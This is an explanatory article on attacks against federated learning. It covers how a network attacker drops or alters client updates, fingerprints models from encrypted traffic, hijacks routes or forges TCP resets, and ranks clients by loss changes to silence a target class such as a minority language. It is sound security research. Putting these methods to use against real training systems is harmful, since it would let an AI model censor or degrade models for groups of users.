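# Network-level and node-level attacks on federated learning

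## Federated learning and the places an attacker can stand

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering that data in one place. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own examples and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and sends out the improved version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes good training data and much of it is private. By 2019, when *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues) surveyed the field, Google and Apple were using the method in their Gboard and QuickType keyboards, and others had proposed it for health records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

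This arrangement leaves the server with little to check, because it receives only the updates, not the examples behind them, and some updates may not arrive. Someone who can block an update in transit or send a wrong one can therefore influence the finished model.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), the server starts each round by picking some of the available clients. A phone typically counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Each chosen client downloads the current model and trains it for a few passes over its own data. For each small batch of examples, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The client then sends back its update, the difference between its final parameters and the ones it downloaded. The server averages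 the updates and adds the result to the global model.

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, the first study of what an attacker on the network can do to such a model, write the server's step as

f_t = f_(t−1) + η(ΣU_i)/m

where f_(t−1) is the old global model, f_t the new one, U_i the update from client i, m the number of clients in the round, and η a learning rate that scales how far the server moves. They set η to 0.25.

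A real model has hundreds of thousands of parameters or more, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the parameter is 2.0 and η is 1. Clients A, B and C send updates of +0.2, +0.4 and +0.9. These sum to 1.5 and average 0.5, so the new value is 2.5. If η were 0.25, the server would move the parameter a quarter as far, to 2.125.

McMahan and colleagues' original version differs only in that it weights each client by the number of examples it holds. A server that cannot see the data may have to trust the number the client reports. In the design for hospitals in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024), for example, clients send the size of their dataset along with the model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists an attack in which a client trains on a small dataset and claims that it is large. This claim has no effect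 under the plain mean, which ignores dataset size.

### Who takes part, and with what data

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and nearly all are always available. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion in principle, of which the server uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 in a round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out because a battery runs low, a connection breaks or the owner picks up the phone. The server may also drop slow devices on purpose once it has enough results, so a missing update is not in itself a sign of an attack.

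The server picks a random subset of clients each round because adding more brings diminishing returns. McMahan and colleagues used a tenth of the clients per round for most of their experiments. Severi and colleagues used ten per round out of 60 or 100. They describe their setting as cross-device, but it is unusually small. In a run of 200 rounds with 60 clients, the average client takes part about 33 times, whereas Avent and colleagues expect a phone to take part in a given training task only once. This difference matters for any attacker who must observe the same client repeatedly to learn which clients to target.

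Random selection also makes the number of malicious clients vary. *SWB-DM* (2026), which proposes a more robust way of combining updates, fixes the malicious share of the population but lets chance decide how many turn up in each round. If 10 clients in 100 are malicious and the server picks 10, one malicious client takes part on average, yet about a third of rounds have none. The average itself shifts when the two groups are not equally available. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the expected malicious share of those taking part as

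b·p_B / (b·p_B + (n − b)·p_H)

for b malicious clients among n, where p_B and p_H are the chances that a malicious and an honest client take part. With 10 malicious clients in 100 and equal chances the share is 10%. If the malicious clients show up twice as often it rises to about 18%. It rises to the same 18% if the honest ones show up half as often, which is something an attacker on the network could try to bring about.

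The clients' data is also uneven, since one person may write in Welsh while another photographs mostly dogs. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in labels (which classes a client holds), in features (what its examples of a class look like) and in quantity. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had images of only two digits. Federated averaging still worked, but one network needed more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with about 20 on shuffled data.

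Severi and colleagues made the data uneven for a different purpose. They chose one class as the target and gave all its training examples to a fixed group of 9, 12 or 15 clients, so that it made up 50% or 60% of each one's local data. Concentrating a class this way makes it plausible that silencing a few clients could do harm, so readers should keep it in mind with every accuracy figure from that study. Real data may be similarly uneven where clients differ by language or region. Availability can also vary with these differences. McMahan and colleagues remark that speakers of American and British English will probably plug in their phones at different times.

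### A missing update and a false one

Severi and colleagues assume that the server averages whatever it receives. If client C's update never reaches the server, the sum is 0.6 and the divisor is 2 rather than 3, so the parameter moves to 2.3. If C's update arrives but is false, with a value of −0.9 instead of the honest +0.9, the parameter falls to 1.9. That is below where it started, although both honest clients' updates would have raised it.

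| What C does | Updates that the server averages | Average | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends its honest update | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sends nothing | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Sends zero | 0.2, 0.4, 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Sends a false update | 0.2, 0.4, −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

A client that sends an update of zero pulls the average update toward zero, whereas a client that sends nothing is left out of the average.

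The larger difference lies in how far each attacker can go. An attacker who only removes updates can choose which honest updates count, and nothing else. As long as at least one gets through, the average stays between the smallest and the largest honest update, which here means a new value somewhere from 2.2 to 2.9. An attacker who writes an update has no such limit unless the server imposes one. To drag the parameter all the way to zero, C needs an average of −2 and therefore sends −6.6. (Boosting is the practice of inflating an update like this, and clipping is the server's limit on its size.)

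One attack removes information from training, and the other adds false information. Removal depends on how scarce the information is. If A and B also hold examples of the digit that C knows, the model can still learn it from them, but more slowly. If only C holds them, silencing C in every round keeps the model from ever training on that digit. A false update does not need uneven data, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that uneven data also helps the poisoner, who can exploit the skew in local updates to steer the global model.

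### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal something about the data behind it, and many systems therefore hide individual updates from the server. Secure aggregation is cryptography that gives the server the sum of the updates and nothing more. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) does this with random masks that cancel out. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Let A and B share the number 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 10. A sends 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2, B sends 0.4 − 7 + 10 = 3.4, and C sends 0.9 − 4 − 10 = −13.1. None of these figures means anything alone, but together they come to 1.5, the correct sum. (The actual protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value gives away nothing about its size.)

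If C drops out, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel, and the server gets 14.6 instead of 0.6. The protocol fixes this with secret sharing, in which clients hold pieces of one another's secrets and the remaining clients can combine enough pieces to remove the leftover masks. It is designed to deliver a correct sum as long as at least half the clients remain. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) treats this robustness as a key requirement because phones unpredictably lose their connection or run out of battery.

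Secure aggregation was designed to protect privacy, and it does not stop either attack. The recovery step works the same way whether C's battery died or someone cut C off. The mask also hides a false update like any other, so the server cannot inspect it before adding it to the sum.

### Two levels of attack

A network-level attacker can observe messages between the parties and interfere with them, for example by blocking them, but does not control what any client computes. A node-level attacker controls a compromised or fake client and chooses the data it trains on or the update it sends. This attacker sees what any client sees, including the global model, but has no power over other clients' messages.

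Researchers have given the node level far more attention than the network level. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data and control of the model through malicious updates in federated learning. It does not list control of the network path, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. Papers that consider the network often treat it separately from attacks by nodes. *MedHE* (2025), a design for hospitals, accounts for an eavesdropper on a compromised router or at an internet provider, but leaves poisoned updates and active interference to later work.

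Whether a network attacker can insert information as well as remove it depends on how the messages are protected. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a system for monitoring drivers, considers an active man in the middle who inserts information by replacing a client's update with a manipulated one before forwarding it. Encryption with an integrity check prevents this, because the server can recognise and discard a tampered message, so tampering achieves no more than dropping the message. Severi and colleagues' network attacker only drops messages, even in the setting where it can read everything. The division between network attackers who remove information and node attackers who insert it holds for authenticated traffic, but should not be assumed elsewhere.

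### Hard cases

The attacker in Severi and colleagues' experiments is the first case that is hard to classify, because it both interferes with the network and takes part as a client. It needs the global model in every round to judge which clients matter, and Severi and colleagues assume that it gets the model by joining as an ordinary client, since anyone can join cross-device learning. If this client trains honestly, or at least sends nothing harmful, the damage comes entirely from the blocked messages, and the attack is still a network-level one. But joining gives the attacker every model only because their protocol sends each new model to every client. In the general template of Avent and colleagues, only the clients selected for a round download it. Under that template, a single client in a population of 60 with ten places per round would see about one model in six, and in a closed federation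 of hospitals the attacker might not be able to join at all.

Malware on a client could rewrite the model update but may only block it from being sent. Judged by what reaches the server, this is a dropping attack, and Severi and colleagues list compromised hosts among the ways to disturb messages. It seems more useful to classify the attack by what it does and to note the attacker's foothold separately. The foothold still matters to a defender because rerouting traffic doesn't stop malware on the client, and the attacker can switch to poisoning at any time.

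A compromised home router is part of the network, even though it is close to the client, because it handles messages that the client has already computed and may have encrypted. *FLARE* (2025) studies an attacker at a wireless access point that carries every client's traffic. The attacker sees the sizes, directions and timing of packets but not their contents. A home router carries only one household's traffic, so blocking fifteen clients in fifteen homes requires compromising fifteen routers. An internet provider's router is harder to compromise but carries traffic for many more clients.

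A network-level attacker may be able to watch traffic, block it, or both. A radio jammer can block traffic without understanding it, and may have no other power. Severi and colleagues point out that jamming is hard to defend against but requires being near the victim, which makes it poorly suited to attacking clients scattered over a country. A jammer with no other source of information also cannot tell which device holds the target class.

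The word "node" can mean a client in the training or a relay, an ordinary computer that forwards messages in an overlay network. A relay that watches or drops what it forwards is a network-level attacker. Severi and colleagues consider relays somewhat easier to compromise than routers, since they are typically ordinary hosts. In onion routing, the sender wraps a message in layers of encryption so that each relay learns only the previous and the next hop. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) applies this to training without a server and assumes an attacker who combines the views of several compromised nodes with monitored links. McMahan and colleagues had already suggested sending updates through Tor, the best-known onion-routing network, because averaging does not require knowing who sent each update. A relay that cannot connect a packet with its sender can still drop it, but will struggle to target particular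 clients. If the relays also train, as they may in a system with no server, one machine can carry out both network-level and node-level attacks, and the two can be distinguished only by what the machine does.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Some attacks aim to make the whole model fail. NIST calls these availability attacks and observes that they are usually noticeable because standard performance metrics fall a long way. A targeted attack aims to degrade the model on one group of examples without affecting the rest. Severi and colleagues study only targeted attacks, and the group they target is one class of the dataset. They suggest that a government might use such an attack to censor word prediction in a minority language, or that a company might use one to tamper with words associated with a competitor. Network engineers would call dropping messages an attack on availability,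 but in these experiments its purpose is targeted.

Each of the two aims needs its own measure. Target accuracy is the share of target-class test examples that the model classifies correctly. Overall accuracy is the same share for the full test set, including the target class. When ten classes are equally common, overall accuracy is the average of the ten class accuracies, so a drop in one class's accuracy lowers it by a tenth as much. If a model that is right 95% of the time on every class starts to misclassify every example of one class, its overall accuracy falls by 9.5 points, to 85.5%. Overall accuracy cannot fall by more than ten points unless accuracy on the other nine classes also drops.

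Severi and colleagues' results follow this arithmetic fairly closely. In one of their digit-recognition settings, dropping and poisoning together cut target accuracy from 80% to zero and overall accuracy from 96% to 87%. A tenth of 80 is 8 points, and the ninth point is rounding or slight damage to other digits. On DBPedia, a text dataset with 14 classes, accuracy fell from 87% to zero on one class and from 96% to 89% overall. An operator who knows what the model ought to score can notice a drop of seven or nine points, but the operator of a new model often does not know that. The drop is also smaller when the targeted group is smaller. If a minority language supplies 2% of the test examples, a model that fails on all of them loses at most two points of overall accuracy.

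Reports of these attacks also mix two ways of stating a loss in accuracy. A fall from 50% to 40% is a loss of ten percentage points, or a relative drop of 20%. Severi and colleagues report a relative drop of about 43.6% in target accuracy on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, for an attacker who could observe only 20 of 60 clients. Their baseline for that class was around 55%, so accuracy fell by roughly 24 points, to about 31%. The same loss in points gives a larger relative drop when the baseline is lower, and some of the classes in these experiments began near 50%.

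## What an attacker on the network path can see and change

Severi and colleagues test their dropping attack under three assumptions about what an attacker on the network can see. In the plaintext setting, clients and server communicate without encryption, and the attacker reads every update. In the encrypted setting, the attacker sees only which clients take part in each round. In the limited-visibility setting, it sees participation for only a fixed subset of the clients. In all three settings, the attacker also has the global model from every round.

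### What leaks in each setting

Severi and colleagues do not expect the plaintext setting in practice, but include it to find the greatest damage that dropping updates could do. The attacker has much the same view of training as the server. It can add one client's update to the old global model and test the result on examples of the target class to see whether that client helped. It can also read the global model as the server sends it out, so it does not need to join as a client. Research reviewed in Gilbert (2022), *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, shows that an attacker who has a client's update can sometimes also reconstruct that client's training examples. Secure aggregation would remove much of this advantage even on an unencrypted connection, because an eavesdropper would read only masked updates.

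Deployments usually encrypt their traffic. They may use HTTPS, the web's standard encryption, IPsec, which encrypts at the level of internet packets, or encryption built into the application. All of these hide an update's contents, but an observer can still see the address that routers need on each packet, and can count and time the packets. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) describes the pattern that a client produces in each round: a burst of download as the global model arrives, near-silence while the client trains, and a burst of upload as the update leaves. The upload takes about four bytes per parameter. The model that *SecureDrive-FL* trains to recognise distracted drivers has about 2.2 million parameters, so each update would be nearly 9 megabytes.

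An attacker can see from the traffic pattern who took part, when, and how much they sent, but cannot tell which clients hold the target class. All clients in a training task normally send updates of the same size, whatever their data. The length of the pause before a client sends its update depends mostly on the speed of the device and the amount of data.

This is why the attacker also needs the global model. In the earlier example, updates from clients A, B and C moved a parameter from 2.0 to 2.5. An attacker who knows the server's learning rate and counts three uploads can work out that the updates sum to 1.5, but not that C contributed 0.9. The attacker has to watch many rounds and notice which clients tend to be present when the model gets better at the target class.

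When an attacker can see only some of the clients, it also matters which ones. Severi and colleagues fix the visible subset before the attack starts, and a setting in their simulation controls how likely it is to include target clients. The attack was stronger when the subset was larger or included more target clients. An attacker who saw 20 of 60 clients picked at random would see on average 5 of the 15 target clients. If the targets were speakers of a minority language, an internet provider in the region where most of them live might see nearly all the target clients and few of the others. Target clients outside the attacker's view also add noise, because when they improve the model, the attacker's method credits the visible clients that took part in the same round.

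Both encrypted settings assume that the attacker can recognise the same client from one round to the next. This can be difficult because phones in one home usually share a public internet address, mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, and a phone's address changes as it moves between networks. An attacker close to the client can look for a hardware or radio identifier instead, but those may change too. *FLARE*, which studies an attacker at a Wi-Fi access point, assumes that devices do not randomise their hardware addresses, although randomisation is a common privacy feature.

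On 5G, a device gets a new temporary identifier each time it reconnects. Shuvo and colleagues link these identifiers by their timing alone. Two identifiers active at once must belong to different devices, while one that appears within half a second of another's disappearance probably belongs to the same device. For longer gaps, the method compares how often each identifier transmits and how much of its traffic is upload. In a recording of about ten minutes, it correctly assigned all eight identifiers to three devices. It may be less accurate in a busy cell, which has far more devices, many of which will disconnect and reconnect at nearly the same moment.

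### Six actions and what encryption does to them

Authenticated encryption combines encryption with an integrity check. The two ends of a connection share a secret key, and the sender uses it to compute a short tag for each message. If someone without the key changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the recipient discards it. HTTPS and properly configured IPsec both work this way.

| Action | On an unprotected connection | Under authenticated encryption |
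|---|---|---|
| Read | The attacker sees the update, its sender, size and timing | The attacker sees only the sender's address, the size and the timing |
| Drop | The update never reaches the server | No change |
| Delay | The update arrives late | No change |
| Replay an old message | The server may count an old update again | Fails if the protocol also numbers its messages |
| Alter | The server averages a false update | The server discards the message, as if the attacker had dropped it |
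| Forge a message in a client's name | The server averages an invented update | The server discards the message |

Replay needs the extra condition because an exact copy of a message carries a valid tag. Protocols number the messages within a connection and agree on new keys for each connection, so a copy arrives with either the wrong number or a key that no longer works. It's also sensible for a client to include the round number in its update, in case an old update arrives by another path.

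A 9-megabyte update fills roughly 6,000 packets, and TCP, the protocol that carries most such connections, resends any that go missing. To drop the update, an attacker has to keep blocking until the client or the server gives up. If the server closes each round at a deadline, a long enough delay has the same effect as a drop. If the server waits for every client, blocking one holds up the whole round, as happened when Shuvo and colleagues jammed a client in a synchronous system. Severi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the server carries on with whatever it has received.

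The attacker can also interfere with messages from the server to the clients. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks at each stage of the process, counts the network as a point of exposure both when the server broadcasts the model and when clients return their updates. A client that never receives the model has nothing to train. On an unprotected connection, an attacker could also alter the model before it reaches a client, and the client would then unknowingly train the altered version.

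### Why altering an update takes more than dropping it

*SecureDrive-FL* simulated a man in the middle who replaced clients' updates. The accuracy of plain federated averaging on ten kinds of driver behaviour fell from 93.8% to 10.4%, about what guessing would achieve. The experiment ran six clients on one computer and did not model TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, so the result applies to a connection with no transport protection.

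Two more robust ways of combining updates withstood the attack in the same test without encryption. The trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme values for each parameter, reached 95.2%, and Krum, which picks the update closest to the others, reached 92.8%. Both methods need most of the updates to be unaltered, so the attacker presumably changed only a minority of the six, but an attacker who controls the server's own connection could change them all.

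Encryption without authentication would not stop an attacker from replacing updates. *SecureDrive-FL* protects updates with homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add numbers without decrypting them. Clients encrypt with a public key, so an attacker can encrypt its own update and substitute it for a real one. To guard against this, the server tests the model on clean examples after each round and discards the round if the model's error differs too much from its running average. This also discards the honest clients' updates, whereas an authentication tag would let the server reject only the false update.

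To change an authenticated update, an attacker has to steal a key, obtain a false certificate, or compromise a machine at one end of the connection. An attacker with the server's private key or a false certificate can pose as the server. A certificate is a statement by a trusted company, the certificate authority, that a key belongs to a certain website or server. If an authority vouches for the attacker's own key instead, the client sets up an encrypted connection with the attacker and sends its update there. The attacker decrypts the update, changes it, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection, and both connections pass their integrity checks.

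Gilbert recounts a case in which a compromised certificate authority issued a certificate for Google to the Iranian government, which could then spy on Google traffic within Iran until the certificate was revoked. A server can make this kind of interception harder by requiring each client to prove its identity with its own key, because the attacker would then also need that key to connect to the server as the client.

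Malware on a client can change the update before the client encrypts it, and malware on the server can read or change updates after the server decrypts them.

Secure aggregation similarly depends on authentic keys. Clients send one another the secrets behind their masks in encrypted messages, which the server relays. Gilbert describes how a malicious server could exploit this by registering fake clients and giving each honest client the fake clients' public keys in place of the real participants' keys. The server could then decrypt the secrets, encrypt them again for the intended recipients, and work out each client's mask.

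In the extreme case, the server poses as the only other client. If the average of the two updates is 0.6 and the server supplied 1.0, the real client must have sent 0.2. Gilbert argues that no secure aggregation protocol can rule this out without a trusted third party to confirm who is taking part. An outsider who impersonated the server with a false certificate could try the same attack.

An attacker who controls a router can drop encrypted updates without having the key, and can usually identify them by their destination address and the size of the traffic burst. The integrity check lets the recipient detect a changed message, but it doesn't protect against dropped messages.

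### Recognising the model from its traffic

Encrypted traffic may also reveal what kind of model the clients are training. The evidence comes from three studies led from George Mason University, with overlapping authors. The first attempt, *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), used traffic inside a single computer. *FLARE* (December 2025) used Wi-Fi traffic, and *FLINT* (July 2026) used 5G traffic.

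In each study, the researchers recorded the traffic of known models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. The two earlier studies distinguish convolutional neural networks (CNNs), typically used for images, from recurrent neural networks (RNNs), typically used for sequences such as sensor readings. The 5G study also covers transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

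| Study | What the researchers captured | Classifier | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain | Packet sizes, directions and timing on one computer | Random forest, support vector machine or gradient boosting | CNN, RNN | Accuracy 100%, 95.65% and 95.65% respectively |
| *FLARE* | The same features of encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, at the access point | Random forests, with a further classifier to combine their outputs | CNN, RNN | F1 of 0.98–0.99 on known models, 0.88–0.91 with unfamiliar ones |
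| Shuvo and colleagues | Unencrypted 5G scheduling messages | Gradient boosting and a recurrent network, combined by logistic regression | CNN, RNN, transformer | Average F1 of 0.93 on known models |

(F1 combines two measures: how many of the traces labelled CNN really are CNNs, and how many of the real CNNs the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.)

The perfect score in the first row deserves little weight. Shuvo and Hossain trained on 16 recordings and tested on 23, so a single mistake would lower the score by more than four percentage points. They also say that the small dataset probably led to overfitting. Their traffic never crossed a real network, although some recordings included web browsing as background noise.

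*FLARE* is a better test because it used three different client devices on real Wi-Fi and a range of models. Its classifier needed only four or five minutes of traffic. But both studies trained their CNNs on images and their RNNs on sequences, so a classifier could have learned to recognise something that goes with the task, such as model size or round duration, rather than the architecture itself. This matters less to an attacker who only wants to guess what kind of data the clients hold, but it makes the results harder to extend to new systems.

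5G encrypts packets over the air, so an observer cannot see them, but the base station also broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that tell each device when it may transmit and how much. Anyone in range with a suitable software-defined radio can decode these messages. Shuvo and colleagues describe their attacker as passive, though it first tries to connect with an unregistered SIM card to obtain the base station's settings. The classifier then takes five minutes of scheduling data at a time and examines how activity is spread over short and long intervals, how regular the rounds are, and how they change. It did best on RNNs, with an F1 of 0.978, and worst on CNNs, at 0.895.

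The 5G classifier rarely recognises when traffic comes from outside its training set. When Shuvo and colleagues gave it background traffic and unfamiliar models, it rejected only 11.1% of these samples and assigned the rest to one of the three architectures. If 3 of 100 devices in a cell were taking part in federated learning and the same rate held for the other 97, the classifier would wrongly label about 86 of them as training a model. An attacker would therefore need another way to find the participants first.

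All three studies used laboratory networks, and the Wi-Fi and 5G tests had three clients each. The studies show that the signal exists under favourable conditions, but it is still unclear how detectable it would be in a crowded commercial network.

### What the architecture is worth to an attacker

*FLARE* suggests several uses for a successful fingerprint. An attacker could use the architecture to guess what kind of data is on the device, or build a similar model on which to prepare misleading inputs or attempts to extract private data. *FLARE* tests only one use, slowing down training. It deprived clients of two-thirds of the bandwidth they needed and measured how much longer the model took to reach 90% accuracy. CNNs took 109% longer when the attack hit one client in a synchronous system and 319% longer when it hit several in an asynchronous one. RNNs took only about 20% longer in both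 cases.

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker choose how much bandwidth to take away. When the attacker mistook a CNN for an RNN, the delays shrank to 0.1% and 40%. Mistaking an RNN for a CNN delayed training more than a correct guess would have, but *FLARE* measured a considerably higher attack cost. An attacker willing to block a client completely would not need this calculation.

Shuvo and colleagues also found that jamming lengthened total training time by 152% for a CNN and 157% for an RNN. They present jamming as a consequence of fingerprinting, but they do not compare it with jamming by an attacker who did not know the architecture, so it is unclear whether the fingerprint helped.

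The fingerprint seems to add very little to Severi and colleagues' attack. An attacker who has joined as a client already has the model, and the fingerprint cannot reveal which clients hold the target class, because all clients in a task share one architecture in standard federated averaging. The fingerprint could help an outsider distinguish two training tasks running on the same network.

### Getting onto the path

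An attacker's position largely determines which of the three settings applies. An attacker near the server, where all the traffic converges, can see every client, as in the encrypted setting. An attacker near the clients sees only those that share an access point, a cell or an internet provider, as in the limited-visibility setting. Severi and colleagues compare the ways of getting into position in general terms but don't estimate what any of them would cost.

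Jamming works only close to the victim, so an attacker needs more resources to cover more places. The 5G tests suggest that an attacker can watch and jam from the same place, because the scheduling messages show which device is active.

An attacker who compromises a router can reach everyone behind it, whether that is one household or thousands of a provider's customers. Some attackers don't have to break in. Severi and colleagues are particularly concerned about a government or company that can exploit an autonomous system (a network under a single operator) whose users live in one region. Such an attacker may need little extra effort to drop selected traffic, and the target group may already be concentrated on its network.

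Route hijacking could reach much further. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to, and other networks accept many of these announcements without checking them. A network that falsely announces the server's addresses can draw in traffic from clients around the world. The attacker must control a network whose announcements others accept. To let the remaining updates through, it also needs a working route to the real server. The announcements are public, so a long hijack risks detection. Cross-device training may take 500 to 10,000 rounds, which would last about six hours to five days at 44 seconds a round, the average for undisturbed CNN training in the 5G tests.

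Transport-level attacks interfere with the connection rather than the route. TLS protects the data inside a TCP connection but not TCP's own control messages, so an attacker who can observe the connection can forge a control message that makes both ends close it. This takes little effort, and the attacker only needs to see packets and send some of its own, not block them. The client may reconnect, and the attacker then has to repeat the attack. IPsec prevents this attack because it also protects the control messages.

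None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed federated system. They rely on simulations and small testbeds, and the precedents that Severi and colleagues cite are attacks on Bitcoin, payment networks and connected cars. A real attack of this kind could also look like ordinary client dropouts.

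## How the attacker finds the clients that matter

An attacker who can block updates must choose which clients' updates to block. Severi and colleagues' procedure scores each client by how much the model improves on the target class when that client takes part.

### Scoring clients by the change in loss

The attacker needs its own set of target-class examples, D*. If the target is a minority language, D* could be sentences in that language. The attacker uses D* to measure the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes with small shifts in the model's confidence, even when its answers stay the same.

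With encrypted traffic, the procedure is as follows:

1. In each round t, the attacker notes which clients take part.
2. It computes the loss of the old and the new global model on D* and takes the difference, L_t = ℓ(f_(t−1), D*) − ℓ(f_t, D*). A positive value means that the model got better at the target class.
3. It adds L_t to the record of every client that took part in the round.
4. After T_N rounds, it averages each client's record and selects the k_N clients with the highest averages.

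In the plaintext setting, the attacker can give each client its own score. It replaces the new global model with f_t^j, the model that client j produced on its own device:

L_t^j = ℓ(f_(t−1), D*) − ℓ(f_t^j, D*)

The limited-visibility attacker uses the encrypted version but can credit only the clients it sees.

Waiting longer improves the ranking, but it also gives the model more time to learn the target class. Severi and colleagues therefore let the attacker start blocking after T_N rounds and repeat the ranking in every later round. Under encryption, later rounds give the attacker no new evidence about clients it already blocks, because their updates no longer affect the global model. If the attacker has blocked the wrong client, it will notice only when other clients' scores overtake that client's.

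### A worked example

Suppose three of six clients take part in each round, and only clients A and B hold the target class. The loss on D* starts at 2.30.

| Round | Participants | Loss before | Loss after | L_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | 2.30 | 2.00 | +0.30 |
| 2 | B, C, E | 2.00 | 1.75 | +0.25 |
| 3 | D, E, F | 1.75 | 1.90 | −0.15 |
| 4 | A, B, F | 1.90 | 1.35 | +0.55 |

Each client takes part twice, so A's average is (0.30 + 0.55)/2 = 0.425. The other averages are 0.40 for B, 0.275 for C, 0.20 for F, 0.075 for D and 0.05 for E. An attacker who wants to block two clients would correctly choose A and B.

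After three rounds, the attacker would have wrongly ranked C above B, because the averages were 0.30 for A, 0.275 for C and 0.25 for B. C did nothing for the target class, but it happened to take part once with A and once with B. An attacker reading plaintext would not have confused B and C, because it could have tested A's update separately in round 1 and B's in round 2.

### Why the attacker needs many rounds

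With 60 clients, 15 of them targets, and ten clients chosen per round, a target client takes part in rounds that contain 3.1 target clients on average, including itself. Any other client takes part in rounds that contain 2.3 on average. The attacker has to detect this difference of less than one client, even though the number of target clients in a round commonly varies between one and four.

The loss also tends to fall fastest early in training, whoever takes part, so a plain average favours clients that the server happened to pick early. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, dealt with this by comparing neighbouring rounds. They wanted to rank clients by overall data quality, using only the combined updates and the list of participants. Clients gain a point if their round improved the model more than the previous one. They lose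 a point if it improved the model less than the next one, and another if it made the model worse. Pejó and colleagues also tried skipping up to ten early rounds and using the size of each improvement instead of points, but these and other adjustments brought only minor gains.

The number of clients mattered more. Pejó and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training with one client that sent reversed updates. Among five clients, it scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average, depending on the dataset and model. Among 100 clients, the gap was 1.4 to 5 points. Each client took part about 40 times in the small group and about ten times in the large one.

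This suggests the attack would be much harder in a large phone deployment. If a phone takes part only once, its average is the change in loss from that one round, which is the same for every participant in the round. The encrypted attack also fails if every client takes part in every round, as might happen in a group of hospitals, because all clients then receive the same score.

Secure aggregation does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attack never needs an individual update. Similarly, *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that a passive observer can often trace confidential information to a particular client despite secure aggregation.

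### How long the attacker has to wait

Severi and colleagues estimate the waiting time with the coupon collector's problem. If each cereal box contains one of n coupons at random, the expected number of boxes needed to collect all n is n·H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the n-th harmonic number. Here the coupons are clients, and each round brings m different ones.

For all 100 clients to appear at least once, with ten per round, Severi and colleagues give about 46 rounds. They use n·ln(n)/m, but the natural logarithm is somewhat smaller than the harmonic number. Berend and Sher (2026), in *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem*, give a more precise formula for batches:

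(n/m)·H_n − ((m − 1)/(2m))·H_n

plus an error that stays bounded as n grows. The subtraction reflects the small advantage of batches, in which no coupon appears twice. With H_100 = 5.19, the formula gives 51.9 − 2.3, or about 50 rounds.

**Plaintext.** An attacker who reads every update only has to wait for the target clients. When i − 1 of the k target clients have appeared, the expected wait for the next is n/(m(k − i + 1)) rounds. The sum of these waits for k_N clients is

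(n/m)(H_k − H_(k−k_N))

For n = 60, m = 10 and k = k_N = 15, this is 6 × H_15 = 6 × 3.32, or about 20 rounds. Severi and colleagues report 16 because they again replace the harmonic number with the logarithm, ln 15 = 2.71. The figure of 20 is slightly too high because a round can bring in several new target clients at once. Allowing for this gives just under 19.

The attacker spends most of this time waiting for the last few target clients. By the same formula, it sees the first ten after about six rounds and needs nearly 14 more to see the other five.

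For the encrypted setting, Severi and colleagues analyse a process of elimination. If a round does not improve the model on the target class, the attacker assumes that no target client took part and rules out all of that round's participants. This is simpler than the averaging their attack actually uses, and it assumes that the attacker can reliably recognise a round without target clients.

The probability of such a round is the number of ways to choose all m participants from the other clients, divided by the number of ways to choose them from everyone:

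C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

For n = 60, k = 15 and m = 10, this is 4.2%, or about one round in 24. Severi and colleagues give 5.6%, or one in 18, because they approximate the ratio by (1 − k/n)^m = 0.75^10, which would be exact only if the server could pick the same client more than once in a round.

The paper's example aims for a precision of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the clients still on the list are target clients. The list must therefore shrink from 60 clients to 50. The paper's upper bound for this is 26 rounds. A single round without target clients is enough to remove ten clients, and the expected wait for such a round is about 24 rounds. The bound is close because it overestimates both how many such rounds the attacker needs and how often they occur, and these errors partly offset each other.

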